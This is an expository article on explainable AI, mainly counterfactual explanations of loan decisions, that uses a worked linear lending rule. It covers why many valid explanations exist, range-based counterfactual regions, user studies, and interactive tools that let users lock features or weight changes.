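# Letting users choose which part of the space of possible explanations to see

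## Why one decision has many valid explanations

A machine-learning model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a decision or a score. The description consists of features, such as income or loan amount, and an instance is a full set of values for them. If a model sorts cases into two groups, such as "approve" and "refuse", the decision boundary is the surface where its output changes from one to the other.

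Explainable AI is the field that tries to give people usable explanations of such outputs. Much of its work on single decisions relies on the counterfactual explanation, a changed version of the instance that would have received a different decision. A typical example is "If your savings had been $8,000 instead of $3,000, you would have got the loan." Researchers use the term recourse for changes that a person can make and that turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one.

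Most decisions have many explanations of this kind. Systems usually show one of them, or a short list, chosen by a rule that the designers fixed in advance. In a smaller line of work, the person receiving the explanation can narrow the set, for instance by locking a feature, comparing options, or asking in words.

### A loan with three features

Imagine a lender that approves an application when

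4 × income + savings − loan ≥ 10

with income in thousands of dollars a month and the other two in thousands of dollars. An applicant with income 2, savings 3 and a requested loan of 6 scores 8 + 3 − 6 = 5. The lender refuses her, and she is five points short.

Each extra thousand of monthly income adds four points, so an income of 3.25 would have been enough on its own, as would savings of 8 or a loan of 1. She could also reach exactly 10 by combining smaller changes, such as an income of 2.5, savings of 4.5 and a loan of 4.5. If *a* is the rise in income, *b* the rise in savings and *c* the cut in the loan, then every choice of non-negative numbers with 4*a* + *b* + *c* = 5 puts her exactly on the boundary. These choices fill a triangle whose corners are the three single-feature changes, so there are infinitely many of them.

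Every point in the triangle corresponds to a true statement about what the lender would have done, and nothing in the rule makes one of them *the* explanation. The model's complexity does not cause this, since the rule fits on one line and the applicant could check it by hand.

### Picking the nearest one

The standard way to pick comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who proposed returning the changed instance closest to the original. For an instance *x*, a model *f* and a desired output *y′*, their method looks for the *x′* that minimises

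λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second, a distance function *d*, penalises moving far from the original case. λ sets the balance between them. The solver finds the best *x′*, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. With complicated models the search can settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than its neighbours but may not be the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues started it from several random positions and kept the best result.

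This doesn't yet specify *d*. As a first choice, they suggested adding up the absolute change in each feature, divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical gap between a value in the data and the median value. Dividing by the MAD makes a change count less in a feature that varies widely across people and more in one that hardly varies. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce sparse answers, in which most features don't change.

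The loan example shows how much depends on the scale. Suppose two lenders use the same approval rule but have different customer data. The MADs for income, savings and the loan are 0.5, 4 and 3 in the first lender's data, and 0.5, 2 and 4 in the second's.

| Distance | Income to 3.25 | Savings to 8 | Loan to 1 | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw changes, added up | 1.25 | 5 | 5 | Earn more |
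| Divided by first lender's MADs | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.67 | Save more |
| Divided by second lender's MADs | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | Borrow less |

With straight-line distance on the raw numbers, the answer is a blend of income of about 3.11, savings of 3.28 and a loan of 5.72. The four distances give four different but correct pieces of advice for the same refusal.

Wachter and colleagues found the same effect with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Under unscaled squared distance, the counterfactual had a grade average of 8.4, which no student can have, and an exam score of 20.6. Under the MAD-weighted distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score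 rose to 34.9. For Black students in the sample, the counterfactuals also changed race to white. These explanations are valid, and they are important because they expose the network's dependence on race, but they offer the students no recourse.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argued that training data cannot supply the right scale for comparing changes to different features. One lender's data might equate a year in the same job with $5,000 of annual income, and a competitor's might equate it with $10,000. Neither figure measures how hard it is for the applicant to make either change. They thought it more sensible to compare changes by the money, effort or time they actually require, which differs from person to person. If a raise takes six months of gruelling work, and six more months in the job would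 qualify the applicant anyway, she would do better to wait. An applicant who needs credit now and already has a better-paid job offer should be told about income instead.

### The explanation space

The feature space and the explanation space are easy to confuse. The feature space contains every possible instance, which for the lender means every combination of income, savings and loan, approved or not. The explanation space contains every explanation of one particular decision that passes a stated test of validity.

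For counterfactuals, the explanation space is a part of the feature space, and its size depends on the test for a valid explanation. If any approved combination counts, the space is everything on the approved side of the boundary, including an applicant with an income of 50 who needs no loan. If the test also forbids unnecessary changes, the space shrinks to the triangle. Other tests might require that the changed instance resemble real customers, or that age never decrease. By deciding what counts as valid, designers therefore make some of the selection before they use any distance measure.

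An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and that would lose this guarantee if any value were removed. The space of abductive explanations is therefore a family of subsets of the features. An abductive explanation tells applicants why they were refused, whereas a counterfactual tells them what would have led to approval. In the loan example, the only abductive explanation is all three values together, because letting any one of them vary makes approval possible. If the lender made no loans below 2, the applicant could no longer get approval by borrowing 1. Income 2 and savings 3 would then guarantee refusal by themselves, since the best attainable score would be 9.

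Three features have only eight subsets, but each added feature doubles that number, and the number of valid explanations can grow almost as fast. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives an example with 21 yes-or-no features and a model that copies the last one. In the world the example model describes, the last feature is "yes" exactly when at least ten of the other twenty are. For an instance where every feature is "yes", any ten of those twenty guarantee the decision, which gives 184,756 explanations, and the last feature alone gives one more.

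Nearly all of those explanations are redundant. Cooper and Amgoud proposed discarding any explanation that covers only some of the instances another one covers, which in this case leaves only the last feature. But their filter can leave more than one explanation. If a model outputs "yes" when either of two independent features is "yes", and both are, then each feature is a sufficient reason and neither covers all of the other's cases. Someone still has to choose between them.

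### Disagreement between methods and between models

So far the model and the kind of explanation have stayed fixed. Varying either one multiplies the explanations further.

US credit law offers a long-standing example of methods that give different explanations. It requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and the official commentary, as Barocas and colleagues recount, suggests comparing the applicant with the average of those who only just passed. Say that average is income 3, savings 4 and loan 6. Our applicant falls short of it by four points on income, one on savings and none on the loan, so the lender would report "insufficient income", whereas the first lender's nearest counterfactual was to save more. The two answers are logically compatible, because one identifies the largest deficit and the other the shortest way across the boundary, but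 they may well look contradictory to an applicant who reads both.

Counterfactual methods also differ among themselves. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, derived five types of counterfactual from a set of formal requirements and found that nearly all existing explainers produce just one of them. The other types include necessary reasons, which are parts of the instance that cannot change without changing the decision. In their example, a classifier recommends the beach on every hot day and something else at any other temperature, so heat is a necessary reason for recommending the beach. Our loan applicant has no necessary reason, because she is still refused if her income rises to 2.1 or if all three features change slightly. A tool built to find necessary reasons would therefore return nothing for her, even though her refusal has infinitely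 many ordinary counterfactuals.

Even a single method can give different explanations of the same decision. LIME, a popular technique, fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of one instance and reports which features weigh most there. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide for the British public sector, warns that the right size for the neighbourhood is unclear and that small changes in it can produce greatly diverging explanations. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) notes that tools offering several methods side by side may also present contradictory evidence for the same outcome.

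Valid explanations also depend on the choice of model. Several models can fit the same data about equally well but base decisions on different reasons, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Suppose the lender had a second rule that predicted past repayments just as accurately: approve when 2 × income + 2 × savings − loan is at least 9. Our applicant scores 4 and fails that one too. Savings of 5.5 would be enough under this second rule, but under the rule in force they would give her a score of 7.5, still well short of approval. She cannot discover this by exploring explanations of one model. The lender chose the model, and giving applicants more control over explanations does not let them change it.

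### Explanations of a network's internals

Researchers might hope to find a single explanation by looking inside a model instead of comparing its inputs and outputs. In mechanistic interpretability, they look inside a neural network for a circuit, a part of the network that carries out some behaviour, and for the algorithm that the circuit implements.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's own criteria single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to enumerate the candidate explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates. When they widened the hidden layers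 from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found this way rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues left open whether language models behave the same way. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the problem persists in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three small pretrained language models on two-step riddles, such as one whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. For each riddle, he overwrote 12 selected neurons with the values they take on the riddle's first step (whose answer is Simba in the example), then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Overwriting all 12 made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in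 common each had the same effect on their own. Such non-overlapping alternatives were much more common where the model had been unsure of its answer, a pattern Yavuz labels exploratory.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would file the same report. He ran one family of circuit-finding tools on GPT-2 small, an early language model, under thousands of combinations of published settings, and turned each circuit into a standard statement like one a regulator might receive. Two statements drawn at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the network's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. Some of the disagreement arose because different settings yield circuits of different sizes, but 27% of pairs still conflicted when size was held constant and only the location was reported.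 Because the settings varied, this result is closer to disagreement between methods than to the strict non-uniqueness in the XOR networks. It also covers only one model and one task.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A researcher who wants to know how the network works has a problem if thousands of incompatible accounts pass every test. Méloux and colleagues allow that this may not be a problem for someone who only needs to predict or steer the network. A loan applicant is in an easier position than either, because her alternative explanations are all true at once and she only needs to find one that suits her.

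### Who does the choosing

The single nearest counterfactual is not guaranteed to suit the applicant. Suppose her salary is fixed, she needs at least 4 for a car, and she could raise her savings to 7 with her family's help. A distance function computed from other customers' data does not include those facts.

Wachter and colleagues recommended showing a diverse set of counterfactuals instead of a single "closest" one. This helps less than one might expect, because the designer still determines which ones the applicant sees, through a rule for diversity instead of a distance function. For example, a designer who wants three options as different from each other as possible will choose the corners of the triangle: income 3.25, savings 8 and loan 1. Each of these breaks one of her conditions. Savings of 6 with a loan of 4 would also get her approved, but she would never see that option.

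A longer list creates problems for both users and lenders. Sokol, Small and Xuan (2025), in *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, observed that explainers tend to return multiple admissible counterfactuals with little guidance on how to tell them apart, and that the number is likely to overwhelm people. Lenders have reason to resist because, as Barocas and colleagues warned, enough explanations will eventually reveal the model. Anyone who knows that our rule is linear can reconstruct all of it from just the three one-feature remedies.

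A system would have to know about each applicant's health, family and plans to work out which explanation she needs. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because a lender that gathered all this to respect her choices would be invading her privacy. They are also uneasy about letting a company decide which true explanation to disclose, since it may decide in the applicant's interest, which is paternalism, or in its own. People other than applicants also need explanations, and their needs differ. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) compares an engineer investigating why a semi-autonomous car failed to slow for a cyclist, who needs every detail of the car's processing, with the driver, who needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist.

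The alternative is to let the person state the conditions. For counterfactuals, Sokol and Flach describe these as user-defined constraints on which features, and how many, may appear in the explanation. They argue that this spares the system the difficult job of modelling the user beforehand. The part of the explanation space that a user asks to see is called the region of interest. For our applicant, the conditions are income 2, loan at least 4 and savings at most 7. The approved combinations that meet them form a small triangle with corners at savings 6 and loan 4, savings 7 and loan 4, and savings 7 and loan 5. A system can display the whole triangle, pick points from it, or return ranges that guarantee approval, and she can use whatever it picks. If she could save no more than 5, the region would be empty, and she would learn that no amount of saving within her means would get her the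 car loan.

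## Explanations given as ranges instead of single points

A search for the nearest counterfactual stops once it reaches the desired decision, so the counterfactual it finds usually lies on the decision boundary or just past it. The loan applicant with income 2, savings 3 and a requested loan of 6 could raise her savings to 8, which brings her score to exactly 10. If a car repair leaves her with 7.9 when she reapplies, she scores 9.9 and the lender refuses her again, although she has saved 98% of the extra money she needed.

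Some systems therefore return a range for each feature. For this lender, the ranges could be income from 2.2 to 2.5, savings from 5.7 to 7 and a loan from 4 to 4.5. They contain infinitely many combinations, but only the least favourable one needs checking, which has the lowest income, the lowest savings and the largest loan. It scores 8.8 + 5.7 − 4.5 = 10, so the lender approves it, and every other combination scores higher. Geometrically, the ranges form a box, which is called a counterfactual region if every point in it gets the desired decision.

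### Properties of a counterfactual region

VanNostrand, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FACET*, introduced the term along with a system of the same name, which explains the decisions of tree ensembles (models that combine the outputs of many decision trees). A later description of the system, by VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanation Analytics*, defines a region as a ball of radius α around a centre x′:

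R = { z : δ(x′, z) ≤ α }, where f(z) is the desired decision for every z in R

Here δ is a distance function and f is the model. The definition gives a region three properties:

- **Class homogeneity:** every point in the region gets the desired decision.
- **Minimum robustness:** a person who aims for the centre can miss it by anything less than α and still get that decision.
- **Subset consistency:** any smaller region cut out of a larger one is itself a counterfactual region.

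Subset consistency allows FACET to replace the ball with a box inside it, which is easier to store and to read.

The robustness property helps an applicant who aims for the centre of a box, but not one who picks the combination that takes the least effort. At the centre of the example box (income 2.35, savings 6.35, loan 4.25), she scores 11.5 and would still get the loan if all three figures moved to the edges of their ranges at once. The combination that takes the least effort is the least favourable corner, where she has no margin and would be refused again if her savings fell by 0.1.

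The ends of the ranges are easy to misread. Someone told to have savings "between 5.7 and 7" might well conclude that 8 would be too much. Under this lender's rule, more savings never hurt, so the upper limit doesn't affect approval. A shorter statement covers more cases: income of at least 2.2, savings of at least 5.7 and a loan of at most 4.5. A system can drop the other limits only when it is known which direction of change never hurts. Tree ensembles often have no such direction, so exceeding an upper limit can change the decision.

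An applicant whose values fall outside the box can still get approval. For example, an applicant with income 3.25, savings 3 and a loan of 6 is outside all three ranges but gets approval. A counterfactual region states conditions that are sufficient for the desired decision, and there are usually many other ways to get it.

### The region requested and the region returned

A system can guarantee a counterfactual region, but that region may lie partly or wholly outside the region of interest the user asked for. Our applicant cannot change her income of 2, needs a loan of at least 4 and can save at most 7. The box above is a valid counterfactual region, but she cannot use it because it starts at an income of 2.2.

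The approved combinations that meet her conditions form a small triangle, which a box cannot fill. The largest box that fits has savings from 6.5 to 7 and a loan from 4 to 4.5, and it covers half of the triangle. It leaves out savings of 6 with a loan of 4, the option that requires her to save the least. Independent ranges are simple to read because she can choose a value from each without looking at the others, but for the same reason they cannot express a trade-off such as "borrow more if you save more".

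Subset consistency is useful when a user's limits are ranges, because the overlap between those limits and a returned box is also a counterfactual region. If the applicant could get a raise to 2.3, she could cut the income range of the first box to 2.2–2.3 and keep the other two ranges without consulting the model again. She could not widen a range this way, because lowering the bottom of the savings range from 5.7 to 5.5, for example, would bring the worst corner down to 9.8.

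FACET's design keeps the two regions apart. The system computes a large collection of boxes in advance, favoring large ones with realistic combinations of values, and then searches the collection for boxes that match the user's conditions. Because any such collection is finite, an empty result can mean either that no approved combination meets the conditions or that some do but none of the stored boxes fits. If every stored box were at least 0.6 wide in both savings and loan, none would fit inside the applicant's triangle, and she might give up on a car loan she could have had. A system could avoid some of these failures by also considering boxes that extend beyond her limits and trimming them.

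Users may also want to say how wide the ranges should be. For example, a freelancer may need a wider income range than a salaried employee, whose income is more predictable. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) criticises earlier methods for not letting users request a level of robustness or confidence, and proposes recourse that meets a target probability. FACET is a partial exception because it accepts a minimum width for each feature.

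### Computing regions by robust optimisation

Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, compute a region by adding a safety requirement to the usual search for the nearest counterfactual:

minimise d(x, x̂) subject to h(x + s) ≥ τ for every s with ‖s‖ ≤ ρ

Here x̂ is the original instance, h is the model's score, τ is the threshold for the desired decision and s is a slip, the difference between the planned values and the ones the person ends up with. The number ρ sets how large a slip the explanation must withstand. If the size of a slip is measured by the largest change in any single feature, the permitted slips form a box around x, which gives a range for each feature.

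For a linear model, the worst slip is easy to find because every feature moves against the applicant by the full ρ. Under the lender's rule, this lowers the score by 4ρ for income, ρ for savings and ρ for the loan, or 6ρ in total, so the centre of the box must score at least 10 + 6ρ. Suppose ρ is 0.25 and the system uses the first lender's distance function, under which saving more was the nearest remedy. The applicant's savings target rises from 8 to 9.5, and the ranges are income 1.75–2.25, savings 9.25–9.75 and loan 5.75–6.25.

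Of the extra 1.5 in savings, 1.0 guards against a fall in her income. If her salary is certain, a target of 8.5 is enough, or 8.25 if she also knows exactly how much she will borrow. The right range widths, like the right distance function, depend on facts about her that are in neither the model nor the lender's data.

Other models are harder, because the requirement covers infinitely many slips and no formula identifies the worst one. Maragno and colleagues handle this with a loop:

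1. Start a list of slips that contains only "no slip".
2. Find the nearest point that gets the desired decision under every slip on the list.
3. Find the permitted slip that takes this point furthest below the threshold.
4. If there is such a slip, add it to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the loan example, the first solution is savings of 8. The worst slip lowers income and savings by 0.25 each and raises the loan by 0.25, which leaves a score of 8.5. After that slip is added to the list, the next solution is savings of 9.5, and no permitted slip brings the score below 10. The loop ends there because the worst slip for a linear rule is the same everywhere. A decision tree has a stepped boundary, so moving the box away from one refused area can push it into another, and the loop may need many rounds.

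The loop is certain to finish, to within a small tolerance, if there is a limit to how fast the score can change. Common neural networks meet this condition, but decision trees do not, since their scores jump at every split. Maragno and colleagues give an example in which the loop runs forever, with the box moving ever closer to a position that still isn't safe. For trees, they substitute a continuous score that equals the threshold throughout the approval areas and falls gradually with distance from the edge inside the refusal areas. This score gives the same decisions as the tree everywhere except on the edges between areas.

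They tested the method on three standard datasets, with 20 cases for each model and a limit of 1,000 seconds per case. Features ran from 0 to 1, and in the harder setting each range was 0.1 wide. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model took about 0.15 seconds and a small decision tree about one second. With a random forest of 100 trees, 13 of the 20 cases ran out of time, and the other seven took an average of 454 seconds. With 100 boosted trees, all 20 ran out of time. When time runs out, the method still returns the safest point it has found, but the region around it is narrower than requested. For the boosted trees, it was on average less than half the requested width. For one neural network on a dataset with 34 features, half of the cases timed out with an average width that rounds to zero, so the region was effectively a single point.

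A wait of several minutes may be acceptable for a refusal letter, but not for a person adjusting limits on a screen. Computing regions in advance avoids the wait, and VanNostrand and colleagues reported that FACET produced explanations an order of magnitude faster than competing methods on eight benchmark datasets. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) also prepares in advance, by indexing the boxes into which a tree ensemble divides the feature space, each with a single decision. It then looks up the nearest box with the desired decision and returns the closest point in it. The output is a single point, but the box around it is a counterfactual region. *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026) still uses the loop, but applies it to another kind of classifier and measures slips relative to how the features vary together in the data.

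Someone must still choose ρ. If slips in *k* features are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the probability that all stay within the box is [2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1]^k, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a 95% probability, ρ has to be about 2.4σ with three features and 3.2σ with 34. These values may be larger than necessary, because a slip that leaves the box may still end in approval. When the distribution is unknown, Maragno and colleagues suggest plotting distance against robustness and letting the decision-maker pick a compromise.

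The method also holds categorical features, such as type of employment, at their current values, and its guarantee covers slips by the applicant but not changes to the model. Maragno and colleagues proved that the first kind of robustness does not ensure the second. For any width of safe region and any tilt of the decision boundary, however slight, there is a case in which the region's centre fails after the tilt.

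Boxes can also describe groups of people who have no recourse. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) looks for the largest such box and proves mathematically that no permitted change would succeed for anyone in it. Suppose applicants could add at most 2 to their savings and change nothing else. Everyone with income up to 2, savings up to 3 and a loan of at least 6 would then have no recourse, since the best score any of them could reach is 7. An auditor could learn this without examining the applicants one by one.

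### Rules that hold with a stated probability

Guaranteeing the desired decision at every point in a range can be slow to compute and can force the range to be narrow. Amoukou and Brunel (2022), in *Rethinking Counterfactual Explanations as Local and Regional Counterfactual Policies*, instead use ranges in which the desired decision is very likely. Some combinations of values inside these ranges may not lead to that decision, so the ranges are not counterfactual regions in the strict sense.

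A local counterfactual rule applies to one person and is built in two steps. The first step looks for the smallest set of features that can be changed, while the rest keep their current values, to give at least a chosen probability of the desired decision. This probability is estimated from similar cases in the data. The second step looks for ranges of those features within which the probability reaches a second, usually high, threshold. Among these ranges, the method selects those that contain the most realistic cases. A random forest supplies both the probabilities and the candidate ranges, since its splits already divide the data into boxes and neighbouring boxes can be merged.

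In one illustration, a 20-year-old who earns 35,000 and works 25 hours a week is refused a loan. The counterfactual rule for this applicant is to work 35 to 50 hours and earn 40,000 to 50,000, with everything else unchanged. For a 25-year-old who earns 45,000 and also works 25 hours, the ranges are 40 to 45 hours and 48,000 to 50,000. A regional counterfactual rule gives one set of ranges for a whole group. For everyone aged 20 to 30 who earns between 20,000 and 45,000, the ranges are 35 to 45 hours and 40,000 to 50,000.

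Regional rules suit an auditor who wants to see how a model treats a group, but they are less reliable for the group's members. For example, the 25-year-old could satisfy the group's rule by working 36 hours at his present salary, but that would put him outside both ranges in his own rule.

The stated probability also needs careful interpretation, because it is an average over the cases in the data that fall within the ranges. Suppose our lender's applicants all have income 2 and want a loan of 4, with savings spread evenly. The range from 5.9 to 9 then leads to approval with a probability of about 97%, since only applicants with savings below 6 fail. But an applicant who saves only the minimum of 5.9 is certain to be refused. People who find saving hard are likely to aim for the low end of a range, where the failures may be concentrated.

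Amoukou and Brunel's tests don't settle how serious this is. On three datasets, with changes in both directions, points drawn from the local rules produced the desired decision at least 90% of the time, and points from the regional rules at least 89%. On two of the datasets, 96% to 98% of the outcomes stayed the same after small random disturbances. But they selected points that looked typical of the data, so the tests give little evidence about the edges of the ranges. The random forest also approximated the model under study, so its probabilities were only as good as that approximation.

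### Whether people understand ranges better than points

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), ran the most direct comparison of ranges and points. They trained a random forest on loan applications with four features: applicant income, co-applicant income, loan amount and loan term. FACET produced explanations for 12 refused applications. The 252 participants, all US adults recruited online, each saw one of six versions. Each version gave either a single value or a range for every feature, in a table, in sentences or as marks on number lines.

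Twelve questions with right and wrong answers measured participants' objective understanding. Those who saw ranges averaged 9.24, compared with 5.46 for those who saw points. They also rated their own understanding higher (18.33 out of 25, compared with 13.49). On the four questions that asked them to predict a decision, they chose "very likely" over the less confident "somewhat likely" 2.17 times on average, compared with 1.31. The form of presentation had no clear effect on understanding, although participants who saw number lines finished about two minutes sooner than those who saw sentences.

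The difference in scores is very large for a study of explanations. How well it measures understanding depends on the twelve questions, four of each of three types.

| Question | How the researchers set it | Expected score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two changes is more likely to get approval, or would neither help? | At most one change matches the explanation | 1.33 |
| Would the lender approve this new applicant? | Some values depart from the explanation; the model approves two of the four applicants | 2 |
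| Which feature of an approved application could least afford a small change? | One value lies near the end of its approved range | 1 |

Guessing at random would give about 4.3 correct predictions out of 12, if either degree of confidence counts as correct. People who saw single points answered about one more question correctly than that, and people who saw ranges answered about five more.

Participants who saw ranges could answer the first and third types of question without knowing anything about how the model works, by checking whether a number was inside a range or close to its end. The same check works for the second type as long as the model refuses the applicants outside the ranges. When asked how they had used the explanation, 59 of the 127 participants who saw ranges described checking values against them, and 42 mentioned something like "wiggle room". Of the 125 who saw points,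 45 said they had judged whether the numbers were close. This is unreliable because a nearby point can be on the wrong side of the boundary.

For recourse, the result is good evidence in favour of ranges, because a refused applicant has to check a range and this format makes that easy. It is weaker evidence that people understood the model. A stricter test would include applicants outside the box whom the model approves, like the one with income 3.25 in our example. Anyone who relied on checking ranges would get those applicants wrong. Some participants also took the number of ranges met as a measure of the chance of approval. Under our lender's rule, though, an applicant with income 1, savings 7 and a loan of 4 meets two of the three ranges and is refused, while the one with income 3.25 meets none and is approved.

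Like single points, ranges did not explain why the model required those values. Across both formats, this confused 69 of the 252 participants. Some recommended changes were a lower income or a larger loan, and a few participants suspected the lender of being predatory.

### Price estimates and reliance on the AI

*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) used a different task and added a group that saw no explanation. Its 236 participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses with help from a random forest, which the instructions called "the AI". The added group saw only the model's prediction. Each of the other groups also saw either feature importance scores, a point counterfactual or ranges. The counterfactuals showed what would lower the predicted price by €50,000. The ranges were generated with the method of Maragno and colleagues and spanned 10%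 of each feature's scale.

In the first part of the experiment, participants saw 20 houses with the AI's prediction and their group's explanation, and estimated the true price. Only the group with ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group with no explanation. In the second part, they estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction for 20 more houses, without seeing the prediction or explanation before estimating. No group did significantly better than another on either estimate, even though participants saw the correct answers and the explanation after each house. In the third part, they chose whether to use the AI's estimate or their own for each of 30 houses. People who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than the group with no explanation when they could see all ten features of the house, but not when the researchers hid three of them.

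Röber and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the types of explanation, so their results don't support the claim in their abstract that ranges are clearly superior. Ranges differed significantly from the control group and points narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), but this doesn't show that ranges are better than points. In the first part, the estimated effect on error was −0.164 for ranges and −0.123 for points, in standardised units. The gap of 0.041 is smaller than the standard error of roughly 0.07 implied by the result for points.

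The smaller errors also may not reflect understanding. Participants could see the AI's prediction, and they generally made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed it. Moving an estimate closer to the AI's prediction would therefore tend to improve it, whether or not the participant had learned anything from the explanation. Guessing the AI's prediction for a new house is a more direct test of understanding, and the ranges made no detectable difference on that task.

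Röber and colleagues count choosing the AI in the third part as demonstrated trust. Relying on the AI more is an improvement only if people do so in the right cases. Suppose the AI is more accurate than a certain person on 70 of 100 houses, and that person can't tell which ones. If they follow it on 50 houses picked at random, they make the better choice on 50 of the 100 houses on average. If an explanation persuades them to follow it on 90, that rises to 66. With an AI that is more accurate on only 30 houses, the same change would reduce it from 50 to 34. An explanation that improved their judgement would help with both AIs, because they would follow each one where it was more accurate and overrule it elsewhere. Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, and acknowledge that their study cannot show whether the extra trust was warranted.

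Both studies tested whether people can read a range that someone else has chosen. Röber and colleagues decided which features of a house could change and how wide the ranges would be. VanNostrand and colleagues told participants to disregard their own preferences about what to change, and included a training question to check that they understood. This instruction was sensible for comparing formats, but it removed the information an applicant would need to specify a region of her own.

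## Setting limits and weights on what may change

An applicant can define her own region of interest with hard limits and preference weights. A hard limit is a condition that every returned explanation must meet, such as "my income stays at 2" or "the loan must be at least 4". A preference weight is a number for how much she wants to avoid changing a feature. Weights change the order in which a system ranks explanations but never remove any of them.

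### How limits and weights differ

Our loan applicant needs 4 × income + savings − loan to reach 10. Suppose she can raise her income to 2.5 at most and needs a loan of at least 4. At those limits, her score is 10 + savings − 4, so she needs savings of at least 4. If she also caps savings at 3.5, her best possible score is 9.5 and no explanation is left. She could get one back by changing any one limit: raising the savings cap to 4, lowering the minimum loan to 3.5, or raising the income cap to 2.625.

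Weights need a common unit for measuring changes. For example, a change of 1 in income, 5 in savings or 5 in the loan could each count as one unit.

| Remedy | Cost at these prices | Cost with the savings and loan weights doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Income to 3.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Savings to 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Loan to 1 | 1 | 2 |

Doubling two of the weights moves the income remedy to the top of the list. The other two remedies are still valid and available.

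If she raises both weights from 1 to 1.2, income stays in last place, but at 1.3 it jumps to first. With a linear rule and penalties that grow in proportion to the change, the answer with the lowest total penalty changes only one feature, unless there is a tie. She therefore can't use weights alone to ask for a plan to save somewhat more and borrow somewhat less.

Limits can get her such a plan. Under her car-loan conditions (income 2, loan at least 4, savings at most 7), the options from savings 6 with loan 4 to savings 7 with loan 5 tie for the smallest total weighted change, which is 1 at the original weights. Changing the weights then determines which one she sees. Doubling the loan weight favours savings 7 with loan 5 (1.2 against 1.4), and doubling the savings weight favours savings 6 with loan 4 (1.6 against 1.8).

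A very large weight can act like a lock only while other features can change instead. Suppose she gives income a weight of 10, locks savings at 3 and needs a loan of at least 4. Cutting the loan to 4 gains two of the five missing points, and the other three can come only from income. The system will recommend an income of 2.75 however high the weight is, whereas it would have returned nothing if she had locked income.

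### Early designs with sliders and locks

Two visual tools from 2020 let users set limits but not weights. One of them, *ViCE* (Gomez, Holter and colleagues, 2020), has a lock button beside each numeric feature. Its algorithm divides each feature's values into ten bins. At every step it tries moving each unlocked feature up or down one bin and keeps the move that shifts the model's output furthest towards the other decision. It stops when the decision flips, or when another move would change more than five features or shift one of them more than five bins.

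Their case study follows a homeowner whose application for a credit line the model rates at 29%, below the required 50%. The tool first suggests changes that include a longer time since the last missed payment. A user in a hurry locks features that take time to change, but the tool then suggests a higher average age of accounts, which also takes time. When the user locks that too, no explanation appears. Unlocking an external risk score, which the applicant cannot change directly, immediately produces one.

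Gomez and colleagues concluded from the empty result that the model relies heavily on time-related features in this case. That is useful to know, but the algorithm can also fail to find an explanation that exists. It takes the best single step each time, so it can miss two changes that help only in combination.

*DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) added sliders for the range of each feature and a cap on how many features may change. The system searches by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the values in the direction that most improves the result. It sets the adjustment to zero for locked features, and at regular intervals it moves any value outside its range to the nearest permitted one.

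One of their scenarios shows why people may need more than one round. In it, an admissions model predicts that a fictional student will be rejected. He locks his university's rating and asks for 15 counterfactuals, but more than half of them need test scores he considers out of reach. He then locks his grade average, caps both test scores and searches again. The few remaining options all require a stronger recommendation letter. Cheng and colleagues also interviewed three medical students, who liked the idea of going through such suggestions with patients, though two of them had doubts about patients using the tool alone.

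### How GAM Coach turns conditions into a search

*GAM COACH* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) combines limits and weights in a web tool for people affected by a model's decisions. The tool works with generalised additive models (GAMs), which score each feature separately and add up the scores. The lender's rule is a very simple GAM. The GAMs in the paper group each feature's values into bins and give every value in a bin the same score. They also give some pairs of features a joint score.

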